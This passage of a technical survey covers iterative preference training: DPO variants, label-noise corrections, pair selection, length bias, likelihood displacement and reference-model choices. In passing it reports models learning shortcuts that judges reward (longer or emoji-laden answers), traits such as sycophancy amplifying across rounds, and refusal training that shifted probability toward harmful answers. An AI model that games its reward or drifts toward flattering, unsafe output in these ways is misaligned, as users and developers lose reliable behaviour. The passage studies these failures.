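This loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. At $\epsilon=0$ it is ordinary DPO, and at $\epsilon=0.5$, where the labels contain no information, the denominator is zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values of $\epsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise.

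The correction changes how much each pair counts. Differentiating the loss gives a weight of

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(-z)+\epsilon\,\sigma(z)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

for a pair with implicit margin $z$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, a pair with a margin of 4 has a weight of 0.14, compared with 0.02 in ordinary DPO. rDPO therefore keeps pushing on pairs that the policy has already learned, to make up for the wrong labels that pull the other way.

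A single flip rate fits poorly when the data mix clear pairs with near-ties. For pairs with a 45% error rate, the correct denominator would be 0.1, which makes the loss and its random variation about ten times larger. The derivation also assumes that flips are random, so it does not correct for a judge that prefers long answers.

Chowdhury and colleagues report that rDPO withstood noise better than ordinary DPO on film reviews and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. Results for related losses are less clear. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) compared several, including rDPO, and its own method, Dr. DPO, did best. With 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO ranked 58.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 55.2% for DPO. But most of that advantage was there without added noise, when Dr. DPO ranked 66.2% correctly and DPO 63.6%. GDPO, a loss from *Geometric-Averaged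 Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), uses graded preferences instead of binary ones. Its lead over DPO also grew only slightly with noise. When the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%, GDPO's win rate fell from 84.3% to 81.1% and DPO's from 83.0% to 79.6%.

### MixDPO

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that near-ties are still useful if the model learns only from the chosen response. In a pilot test, they divided UltraFeedback into three bands by the difference between the two responses' ratings, then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each band. The smaller the difference, the worse the trained model performed. In another test, DPO on 2,000 pairs with identical ratings left the same model slightly worse than before training.

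Their method, MixDPO, uses a single threshold instead of the three bands. It sorts the pairs from largest rating difference to smallest and trains with DPO on those whose ratings differ by at least 0.5. It then switches to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the data. Fine-tuning doesn't train the model against the rejected response, so wrongly labelling a response as rejected does little harm. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. SelectiveDPO is the filter by Gao and colleagues that drops the hardest half of the pairs.

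| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard (ties count half) | MT-Bench (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 3.7% | 10.2% | 7.8% | 4.82 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% | 31.2% | 5.94 |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 32.1% | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 26.3% | 6.17 |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench but did worse than plain DPO on Arena-Hard. With Mistral 7B it beat DPO on all three, raising the length-controlled win rate from 5.1% to 7.7%. An ablation on Llama 3 8B ran the same DPO stage and then either fine-tuned on the near-ties or dropped them. Fine-tuning clearly improved the length-controlled win rate but not the raw one, so it may help partly by shortening responses.

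The gain depends heavily on which pairs go to fine-tuning.

| Threshold | Pairs used for fine-tuning | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| 1 | 18,653 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

At the highest threshold, half the data went to fine-tuning and the length-controlled win rate returned to its starting value. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses of every pair gave only 0.3%, so these responses seem to be poor examples to imitate. When Pang and colleagues measured the gap with a reward model instead of the original ratings, the length-controlled result was 7.1%, below plain DPO. Swapping the tenth of pairs with the narrowest gaps with the next-narrowest tenth gave 8.7%. The results depend so much on which pairs are selected that it is hard to conclude that near-ties in general are good material for fine-tuning.

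### What a fixed threshold does over several rounds

If the reward gaps between responses shrink as training goes on, a fixed threshold will discard more pairs each round. Suppose the true rewards of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution, and developers drop every pair with a gap below 1. They will keep 72% of random pairs if the standard deviation is 2, 16% if it is 0.5, and only 0.04% if it is 0.2. The remaining pairs are also unrepresentative, because they come mostly from prompts that the policy still handles badly and from responses with gross failures. The policy therefore gets little training on the finer points of the answers it now writes well.

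An alternative is to keep a fixed share of pairs. Deng and colleagues did this for three rounds, keeping the best quarter of pairs in each, and the advantage over using all pairs was larger in the third round than in the first. But a fixed share preserves the amount of data, not its reliability. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the half of random pairs with the widest gaps has an average gap of 0.36. A labeller would be right about 59% of the time at that gap.

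Developers can limit the skew by filtering within categories of prompts. Lin and colleagues held the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness pairs constant and saw no significant skew towards either when they kept more than half the data. This method limits skew only between categories that the developers have defined.

Discarding the harder pairs may lose little. Wibisono and colleagues matched the results of training on the full data by using only the easiest fifth, but they did so for a given dataset with an oracle reward model, not for successive rounds in which the easy pairs run out. MixDPO discards no pairs, but a fixed threshold would send a growing share of them to fine-tuning as rounds progress, and its results got much worse when that share grew. Pang and colleagues tested MixDPO only on fixed datasets.

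Order-swapping adapts better because it tests whether the judge can tell two responses apart, not how far apart they are on a fixed scale. If the judge improves along with the policy, the share of usable pairs need not fall. If it falls even with a better judge, loosening the filter only adds more pairs whose labels are guesses, and the next round needs candidates that differ more.

### Models that judge themselves

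When the policy is its own judge, an error can affect both the current labels and the model that produces the next ones. If the model prefers answers that end with a tip, training makes it write more of them and may also make it rate them more highly. The judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* drifted in this way, and after two rounds of training it gave the same responses higher scores than before. An order-swap check would not reveal this drift, because the judge can still be consistent within a round.

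A consistency check between rounds can remove some mislabelled pairs. The current model and the previous round's model rank the same candidates, and developers drop a pair, or give it less weight, if the two disagree on its order. This removes preferences that appeared in the latest round, including random ones that training would otherwise have reinforced. It also removes some pairs that the current model judges more accurately than the previous one did. The two models share nearly all of their training, so their errors are probably more strongly correlated than those of Kohli's judges, and the check will not catch a bias they both inherited from the original model. Detecting such a bias requires an outside judge or human labels.

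### How a better policy can make a good verifier look worse

Developers who retrain their judge between rounds need to know when it has become less accurate. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show that a common test for this can give the wrong answer because the policy has improved. They study tasks with two requirements and a verifier that checks only one of them. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, for example, a response must give the correct answer in the required format, and the verifier scores only the format.

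The test is the verifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random success above a random failure. Let $q$ be the share of failures that already satisfy the verifier's own requirement. Then

$$\text{AUC}=(1-q)\,A_{\text{own}}+q\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ measures how well the verifier separates successes from failures of its own requirement, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ how well it separates them from the other failures. A perfect format checker has an $A_{\text{own}}$ of 1 and an $A_{\text{cross}}$ of one half, since it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one in the same format. Its AUC is $1-q/2$.

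DPO raised the share of correctly formatted responses on GSM8K from 42% to 98%. After that, nearly all the remaining failures were wrong answers in the right format, so $q$ rose from 0.16 to 0.96. The verifier's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, barely better than chance, although $A_{\text{own}}$ stayed above 0.99.

Retraining a verifier in response to the low score can make it worse. In a second task, language models designed programs for processing heart signals under limits on memory and computing time. Cieślak and Łubiński took a verifier that checked those limits and retrained it on the improved policy's outputs, with overall success as the label. Its AUC for the limits, measured on the original policy's outputs, fell from 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.91. Retraining on the correct labels still lowered the AUC to 0.77 in one of four settings, because the new outputs contained so few violations.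 Adding an equal number of the original policy's outputs to the training data restored it to 1.00 in all four.

These verifiers were small classifiers and the limits were exact, so the damage may be larger or smaller when a language model judges helpfulness. But the arithmetic applies to any judge that scores one criterion while its developers test it on overall success. Developers should test each criterion separately and keep old failures in both the test set and the retraining data.

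### Why a good scorer can build poor pairs

Cieślak and Łubiński also found that the best scorer for picking a response is not necessarily the best for building pairs. They trained a 1.5B Qwen model to write engine designs that had to be feasible to manufacture and close to a target mass. One score combined the two requirements, with an adjustable weight on feasibility. For each specification, they ranked 16 designs by this score and paired the top four with the bottom four.

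| Weight on feasibility | Top-ranked design succeeds, before training | Feasible designs, chosen minus rejected | Success after DPO, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 64 points | 59.6% |
| 0.1 | 13.4% | 48 points | 77.0% |
| 0.005 | 23.8% | 13 points | 57.1% |

The lowest weight worked best for picking a successful design but produced the worst policy. Picking a design uses only the top of the ranking, while a preference pair also uses the bottom. With a weight of 0.005, the rejected designs were far from the target mass but feasible almost as often as the chosen ones, so the pairs taught the model little about feasibility. With a weight of 1, the pairs differed in feasibility but hardly at all in mass. With the middle weight, they differed clearly in both.

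A rule for finding that middle weight automatically did not carry over reliably to the heart-signal task. A simpler method ranks designs that pass a feasibility check above those that fail, then orders each group by mass. On the engine task, this method reached 75.8%, about as good as the best weight, with no weight to tune. On the heart-signal task, policies trained with the automatic rule succeeded less often than those from the simpler method, by 34 percentage points with Llama and 19 with Phi. With Gemma they did 12 points better, but every Gemma policy fell far short of a single fixed program that ignored the specifications.

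## Making the two responses differ in the quality that matters

The engine designs show that a correctly labelled pair can leave out a difference the model needs to learn. Written responses can differ in length, layout and tone as well as quality, and DPO makes the policy more likely to produce whatever sets the chosen responses apart, including features nobody meant to reward. If the two responses hardly differ, training can make the chosen response less probable.

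### How responses grow longer over rounds

The best-documented shortcut is length. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7B model for three rounds with a reward model as the judge. Before training, its AlpacaEval 2 responses averaged 1,376 characters. After three rounds of plain DPO they averaged about 5,600, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-4. The raw win rate was 57.6%, but the length-controlled rate was 45.5%. On Arena-Hard, the model scored 18.1% after three rounds, less than the 22.1% after a single round.

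Other loops show the same pattern. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the win rate after three rounds was 30.5%, or 24.2% when controlled for length, and the team suspected that its reward model favoured long responses. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports that responses grew longer under every iterative DPO baseline it tested.

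Liu and colleagues countered this by adding the difference in length to the implicit margin $z$:

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(z+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) and $\alpha$ is 0.02. At the start of a round, when $z$ is zero, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 2 to the margin, which cuts the pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.12. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88. Training therefore relies most on pairs in which the better response is also the shorter one.

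| | Before training | Round 1 (no penalty) | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 1,376 | 2,058 | 1,938 | 2,045 |
| Length-controlled win rate | 17.7% | 29.4% | 42.1% | 50.5% |

The penalty kept response length steady and raised the final length-controlled win rate by five points over plain DPO. But the Arena-Hard score recovered only to 20.7%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% before training to 65.8%.

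Rebalancing the data seems to limit response length much less. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) found that DPO increased a Qwen3-8B model's average response length from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens on a Russian version of Arena-Hard. When they rebalanced the pairs to favour shorter chosen responses, the average was still 2,010. This may be because judges reward completeness, and a policy that learns to cover more points will write more even if its training pairs are matched for length.

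The same team then switched to reinforcement learning with a penalty on responses longer than a larger model's answer to the same prompt. The average response length fell to 1,274 tokens, and to 1,220 with a stronger KL penalty, while the benchmark score was about the same as with DPO. The length penalty accounts for most of the reduction, because reinforcement learning without it made responses longer, as the model started generating extra questions and answering them.

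The DPO loss can add a length effect of its own, as *Limite 1B* (2026) points out, because the implicit margin is a sum over tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02 in both responses. A chosen response of 300 tokens gains 6 and a rejected one of 100 tokens gains 2, so at $\beta=0.1$ the margin is 0.4, even though the policy hasn't learned to favor either response per token. *Limite 1B* describes a loss that averages over tokens instead, which would make this margin zero. Averaging doesn't correct the labels, though, and a judge biased toward long responses will still choose them.

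Preference training can improve a model without making its responses longer. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), one round of DPO shortened a supervised fine-tuned model's Arena-Hard responses from 1,254 to 921 tokens and raised its win rate from 9.9% to 38.5%. Before training, developers can compare the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses to see whether a round is likely to lengthen or shorten the model's responses.

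### Cues to the source model

When one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, any habit that only the first model has identifies a response as chosen. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, trained Llama 2 7B Chat to prefer responses from Gemma 2 9B over those from Mistral 7B. Llama's raw win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 10.4% to 9.0%. Of the ten tokens that became most common in its responses after training, five were emoji tokens and most of the others were marks for bold text and bullet points. Many of these were also much more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's.

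Results were worse on mathematics, where accuracy on GSM8K fell from 23.9% to 18.2% with human-written solutions as the chosen responses and the model's own as the rejected ones. The model had learned to write more digits, often in repetitive and meaningless calculations.

Using a judge weakens the cue. When a reward model ranked the same Gemma and Mistral responses, Gemma wrote only about 70% of the chosen ones, and the raw win rate rose to 11.5%. This may help explain the mixed results of two-model contrasts. Geng and colleagues, who got large gains without a judge, took both responses from the same model family, so the two models probably wrote in similar ways.

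Huang and Goyal also asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between two responses. In the fixed Gemma-over-Mistral pairs, 36% of the differences were improvements in a relevant quality such as correctness, but only 19% were when it compared the model's responses before and after training. For pairs that Llama 2 wrote itself and a reward model ranked, the share was 42% in the pairs and 30% after training. The gap between the two kinds of data thus grew from 6 percentage points in the pairs to 11 in what the model learned.

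One check that takes little compute is to train a small classifier to pick out the chosen response using only length, formatting marks and emoji. If it does much better than chance on held-out pairs, the policy can use the same features.

### When a contrast amplifies unrelated traits

In a training loop, a cue can also grow from round to round. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* tests this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The team first gave the model a trait, such as superstitious optimism ("lucky") or a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"), by running DPO on 100 pairs in which the chosen responses showed the trait and the rejected ones came from the initial model. In each later cycle, the previous cycle's model wrote the chosen responses and the initial model wrote the rejected ones, with no judge comparing them. The prompts were open-ended requests for advice, and each cycle trained for one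 epoch on 40 to 160 pairs, with $\beta$ between 0.025 and 0.4. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait on 12 test prompts.

The outcome depended on the model from which each cycle started, which also served as the reference model.

| Each cycle starts from | Rejected responses from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The previous cycle's model | The initial model | "Lucky" and "bliss" grew strongly, misanthropy moderately, harmful advice very little |
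| The previous cycle's model | The model from two cycles earlier | "Lucky" grew reliably |
| The initial model | The initial model | Mostly no growth |

In the last set-up, the trait grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and it stopped growing after the second cycle. In the first set-up, the trait kept growing to an extreme in some runs. According to GPT-4o-mini's scores, the model usually stayed coherent, though its sentences became much shorter in one run that the team examined closely.

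The trait is one of the most consistent differences between the current model and the initial one, so each cycle strengthens it in the policy. These increases accumulate when training continues from the previous model. Restarting from the initial model discards them, and the trait can then persist only through the new chosen responses.

Wang and colleagues' anchored rejection also uses the initial model's responses and continues from the previous model, but a judge picks the rejected response. This should stop traits the judge dislikes from growing, but not traits it likes, and their judge was the policy itself. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* names sycophancy as a trait likely to grow, because users may consistently prefer agreeable answers. That paper's experiments were small and none included a judge, so they establish a risk for training loops that use one but don't measure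 it.

### How training can lower the chosen response's probability

Near-identical responses avoid most of these cues, but training on them is prone to likelihood displacement. An example is a pair in which the chosen response is "Starch hardens faster in the cold" and the rejected one is "Starch hardens quicker in the cold".

1. Both begin with "Starch hardens", so the gradients for those words cancel exactly.
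2. The third word differs. Training favours "faster" over "quicker".
3. Both end with "in the cold". The preceding text is slightly different, but the model's internal state is almost the same, so these gradients nearly cancel as well.

Nearly the whole update therefore concerns the third word. For simplicity, suppose the internal state at that point is a single number for how strongly the next word should suggest speed. Lowering this number by 1 reduces the log-score of "faster" by 1 and that of "quicker" by 2, and increases that of "slower" by 1. The gradient step that favours "faster" over "quicker" lowers the number.

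| Internal state lowered by | "faster" (chosen) | "quicker" (rejected) | "slower" (in neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 60.4% | 27.3% | 12.3% |
| 0.5 | 56.9% | 17.3% | 25.8% |
| 1 | 41.4% | 7.6% | 51.0% |

The ratio of "faster" to "quicker" rises throughout, from 2 to 5.4, so the loss keeps falling. But "faster", the chosen word, ends up less probable than before, and the most probable answer is now false. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a similar pattern in a DPO experiment, where the chosen response's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, while the rejected response's fell throughout. A real model's internal state has thousands of numbers, so the damage is usually less extreme.

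The general condition follows from the DPO gradient. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small step on the pair changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l.$$

The first term is how much training on the chosen response raises its probability, and the second is how much suppressing the rejected response lowers that same probability. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) describes the same two opposing terms. The chosen response loses probability when the second term is larger, which requires the two responses' gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be larger. A rejected response can have the larger gradient if it has more words, or words to which the model assigns lower probability.

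### Razin and colleagues' similarity score

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, coined the term "likelihood displacement" and derived a score that predicts it without computing gradients. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's internal representations over all the positions in the chosen and rejected responses. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

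$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2.$$

This reverses the sign of the gradient condition and uses representations in place of gradients, so a higher score predicts a larger fall. If $H_w$ is (3, 1) and $H_l$ is (6, 2), the score is 20 − 10 = 10. If $H_l$ is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4. Long rejected responses tend to score high because they add more terms to $H_l$, and nearly all the products between representations are positive.

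Razin and colleagues first trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and the probability of "Yes" rose. They call this kind of displacement catastrophic. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but it shifted to variants such as a lower-case "yes", which they call benign displacement.

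They then ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained separate models on 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. Training on pairs with higher scores lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses more, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. Neither edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) nor the similarity of the final representations predicted the falls. Similar text is therefore not a problem in itself, which fits the example of `max(xs)` and `max(0, max(xs))`.

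The last experiment in "Unintentional Unalignment" resembles a late training round. It started with models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two responses to each request, and used DPO to train the models to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Although the training was meant only to teach refusal, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B.

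Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. It also raised refusal rates more than adding a fine-tuning term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. So in a round like this one, a developer may have to discard at least 85% of the data.

### Whether displacement is always a fault

Later papers question how much displacement matters. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that it is part of learning complex preferences. The chosen responses are often among the most probable to begin with, and a policy that learns many criteria at once spreads its probability more widely, which makes those responses less probable. *AlphaPO* (2025) argues that limited displacement can help with diversity and generalisation, while too much does harm. Razin and colleagues themselves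 accept that displacement is often harmless in general instruction following.

The disagreement is mostly about which responses gain the probability that the chosen responses lose. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one training step on a pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning and barely affected unrelated ones. Nothing of value is lost if a chosen answer's probability moves to its paraphrases, but in the refusal experiment it moved to harmful answers. When the log-probability of chosen responses falls, it is therefore worth sampling from the policy and reading what has replaced them.

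Discarding pairs of similar responses may also waste information. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests that such pairs can still be useful locally, even if they do not suit margin-based losses like DPO's.

### Dividing the reward gap by the distance

Huang and Goyal's own method looks for pairs with a large difference in quality and few other differences. Their distance-calibrated reward margin, DCRM, is

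$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r)-0.5}{e+p+1}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward gap, $e$ is the edit distance in tokens, and $p$ is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. The table applies the formula to three versions of the bread pair, with made-up but plausible gaps and distances.

| Version | Chosen / rejected | Reward gap | $e+p$ | DCRM | What it would teach |
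|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | A long answer with a heading, bullet points and the right cause / "It's the cold." | 4 | 250 | 0.002 | Write more and add formatting |
| Near-identical | "Starch hardens faster in the cold" / "Starch hardens quicker in the cold" | 0.1 | 2 | 0.008 | A taste in synonyms, with a risk of displacement |
| Targeted | "Starch hardens faster in the cold, so freeze spare slices" / "Fridge air is dry, so freeze spare slices" | 2 | 15 | 0.024 | The right cause |

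The targeted pair ranks highest by DCRM. But if the pool held only the other two pairs, the near-identical one would rank first, even though its label has only a 52% chance of being right under the Bradley-Terry formula. Requiring a minimum reward gap would prevent that. The ranking also depends on the reward model's scale. Huang and Goyal's average gaps were only 0.01 to 0.04, a range in which DCRM's numerator grows in proportion to the gap. With gaps of several points, the sigmoid levels off and distance affects the ranking more.

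To test the rule, they trained three small models for a single round on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, they chose the pair with the highest DCRM from all possible pairs in a pool of responses. The table compares this with choosing the pair with the largest reward gap from the same kind of pool, using length-controlled win rate with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Source of the responses | Rule | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2B |
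|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.6% | 14.2% | 16.1% |
| The policy itself | Largest gap | 22.4% | 22.8% | 27.0% |
| | Highest DCRM | 22.4% | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Largest gap | 15.5% | 19.4% | 23.0% |
| | Highest DCRM | 17.4% | 21.7% | 26.7% |
| One response from each of two other models | Largest gap | 16.2% | 21.7% | 24.4% |
| | Highest DCRM | 16.8% | 24.5% | 26.1% |

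DCRM did at least as well in all nine comparisons, but its average gain was only 1.0 point for on-policy responses, which are already fairly alike. Huang and Goyal suggest this similarity is why Llama 2 gained almost nothing from its own responses. Across their trained models, the average DCRM of the data correlated with improvement on AlpacaEval at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. On MT-Bench, the correlation for DCRM was only 0.20.

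They also tested the formula on Llama 2's own responses with each part removed in turn. Without the reward gap, the rule picked the closest pair, and the win rate dropped to 14.8%, barely above the untrained model's. Without the edit distance, the length-controlled win rate rose to 24.0%, though Arena-Hard fell from 16.1% to 14.6%. The reward gap is therefore essential, but the best measure of distance remains unsettled. DCRM also has no term for how similar the two responses' representations are, so a developer worried about displacement would have to check CHES separately.

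### Revising a response instead of choosing another

Selection can find a targeted pair only if the policy happens to write one. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) create the pair directly with CLAIR, a method from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. The policy writes a response, which becomes the rejected one, and a stronger model improves it with as few changes as possible to produce the chosen one.

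They tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with GPT-4 Turbo as both reviser and judge. Four datasets used the same 32,000 prompts.

| How the team made the pairs | Shared tokens | Edit distance in characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revises the policy's response | 43% | 1,108 |
| GPT-4 Turbo judges two responses from the policy | 39% | 1,258 |
| Existing judged pairs from other models | 18% | 1,203 |
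| GPT-4 Turbo writes a new response, always chosen | 24% | 1,607 |

The revised pairs gave the best performance. The most informative comparison is with the last row, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote both sets of chosen responses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the closer contrast was the main reason for the gain, and that a model can get worse when good chosen responses differ from the rejected ones in many uncontrolled ways. Their best model improved by 7.65 points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark that closely tracks human rankings of models, and closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. Revision doesn't account for all of that improvement, because the model was also trained with a new loss.

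By these measures, a revision and its original were only slightly closer to each other than two samples from the policy, so the revisions were less minimal than the name suggests. In the team's example, the original response counts two Paris restaurants in a table that lists three. The revision corrects the count, but it also adds a remark on Paris's fame for food and lengthens the conclusion. The instructions had asked for clarity, correctness and engagement. A policy trained on such pairs may learn the embellishment along with the correction. An instruction only to fix errors and keep the length and layout should give a cleaner contrast.

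Revision also depends on a reviser that can still find faults in the policy's responses. As the policy catches up with the reviser, more of the edits will change only the wording, such as "faster" to "quicker". A separate judge should therefore compare each revision with the original and drop pairs in which the revision is not clearly better.

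## Setting the loss, the reference model and the budget between rounds

After selecting a round's pairs, developers can still choose the reference model, the form of the loss and how many pairs to use in each round. These choices determine how far the policy moves and how evenly it learns from the pairs.

### Keeping, resetting or moving the reference model

Developers can keep the original reference model, reset it to the current policy every round, or move it gradually. There are two ways to move it gradually, and they lead to different results over many rounds. TR-DPO, a method described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, uses a moving average. Every set number of steps, it moves the reference model's parameters a fraction $a$ of the way towards the policy's:

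$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow a\,\theta + (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}.$$

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse a blend that always includes the original model $\pi_0$:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \;\propto\; \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_0^{1-\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 keeps the original reference, and setting it to 1 is a full reset.

The table shows the total drift if every round reaches its optimum under the same reward. Drift is the change in the log-odds between two responses since the starting model, in multiples of the first round's shift. For the moving average, we also assume one update per round and treat averaging parameters as averaging log-probabilities, which is only approximately true.

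| Reference model | 1 round | 3 rounds | 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model kept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal blend of original model and current policy | 1 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Moving average, halfway to the policy after each round | 1 | 2 | 5.5 | none |
| Reset to the current policy | 1 | 3 | 10 | none |

The blend caps the drift, which the moving average only slows. In the bread example, one round at its optimum moved the split between the two versions to 88/12. With the equal blend, further rounds would never move it beyond 98/2. The blend also keeps half of each carried-over margin, so a pair with a margin of 2 against the original model starts the round with a weight of 0.27.

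Chen and colleagues prove that repeating full resets indefinitely can fail in two ways. If the judge's preferences rank the responses consistently enough, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the top one. If the preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the policy can circle forever. A smaller $\alpha$, a stronger penalty or more off-policy responses make training more stable. The proofs cover IPO, the variant with a squared loss, and a parallel analysis of DPO gives similar results. They also simulated 3,000 rounds on about 5,000 small preference tables, each built from human ratings of four responses, and saw both patterns. No developer runs that many rounds, and the simulations didn't use a language model, so they show what could go wrong but not how soon.

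*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the best theoretical case for resets. With a fixed reference model, the policy can only get close to the highest reward if the penalty for moving away from the reference is weak. But under a weak penalty, ordinary reinforcement learning can make the best response rarer even as the average reward rises. Suppose a policy gives the best response (reward 1) 17% of the time, a nearly as good one (reward 0.9) 70% of the time and a poor one (reward 0) 13% of the time. A small gradient step makes the poor response less likely, but the 0.9 response gains so much probability that the best one loses a little too. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six, yet training needs exponentially many steps to get close to the highest reward.

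With resets, the penalty can be strong, so each round is a small step that is easy to get right. If every round reaches its optimum, the shortfall from the highest reward after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{\beta \log C}{T},$$

where $C$ is the average number of samples the starting model needs to produce a best response. With $C=6$, $\beta=1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, 18 rounds bring the policy within 0.1 of the highest reward. This result is for reinforcement learning on a known reward, not for DPO on labelled pairs. When the reward is exact, all of the drift towards it is improvement. When it comes from an imperfect judge, the same drift also amplifies the judge's mistakes.

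### Errors carried forward by resets

*TPMM-DPO* measures this by deliberately adding wrong labels. The team trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Between rounds, the policy wrote new responses, a reward model scored them to form pairs, and the team swapped a set share of the labels at random. In the ordinary version, the previous round's policy became the reference model. TPMM-DPO instead uses a weighted average of the parameters of all the models so far, and learns the averaging weights from preference pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's responses to those of the starting model.

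| Labels swapped | Reference model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Previous policy | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| | Merged models | 58.2% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | Previous policy | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| | Merged models | 56.8% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | Previous policy | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| | Merged models | 53.0% | 57.4% | 58.9% |

Without added label errors, the model kept improving with plain resets, so resetting does not by itself cause a decline within three rounds. With 10% of labels swapped, the win rate fell by 1.8 points in the third round. That drop is close to the sampling error on 1,000 test prompts, but the win rate fell by 6.3 points on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward model that had ranked the training responses also scored the third model lower than the second.

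Most of the gain from merging can't come from protection against the swapped labels, because its lead in the third round was 6.9 points with no added errors, 8.7 with 10% and 5.7 with 30%. With 10% swapped, a plain average of the models reached 63.7%, and rDPO, the loss that corrects for a known error rate, reached 65.9%. The team reports no run that kept the original reference model throughout, so it is unclear whether merging beats never resetting the reference model, or how much of the damage came through the reference model rather than the policy's own parameters.

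### Holding the gradient weight near a target

In a long round, or with a fixed reference model, margins grow and the pairs' weights fall. LSC-DPO, the method by Qu and colleagues, counters this by adjusting $\beta$ during training. Let $m_k$ be the average log-ratio difference in batch $k$ before multiplication by $\beta$, so that the average implicit margin is $\beta_k m_k$. After each batch, the method sets

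$$\beta_{k+1}=\beta_k\,e^{-\eta(\beta_k m_k - z^*)},$$

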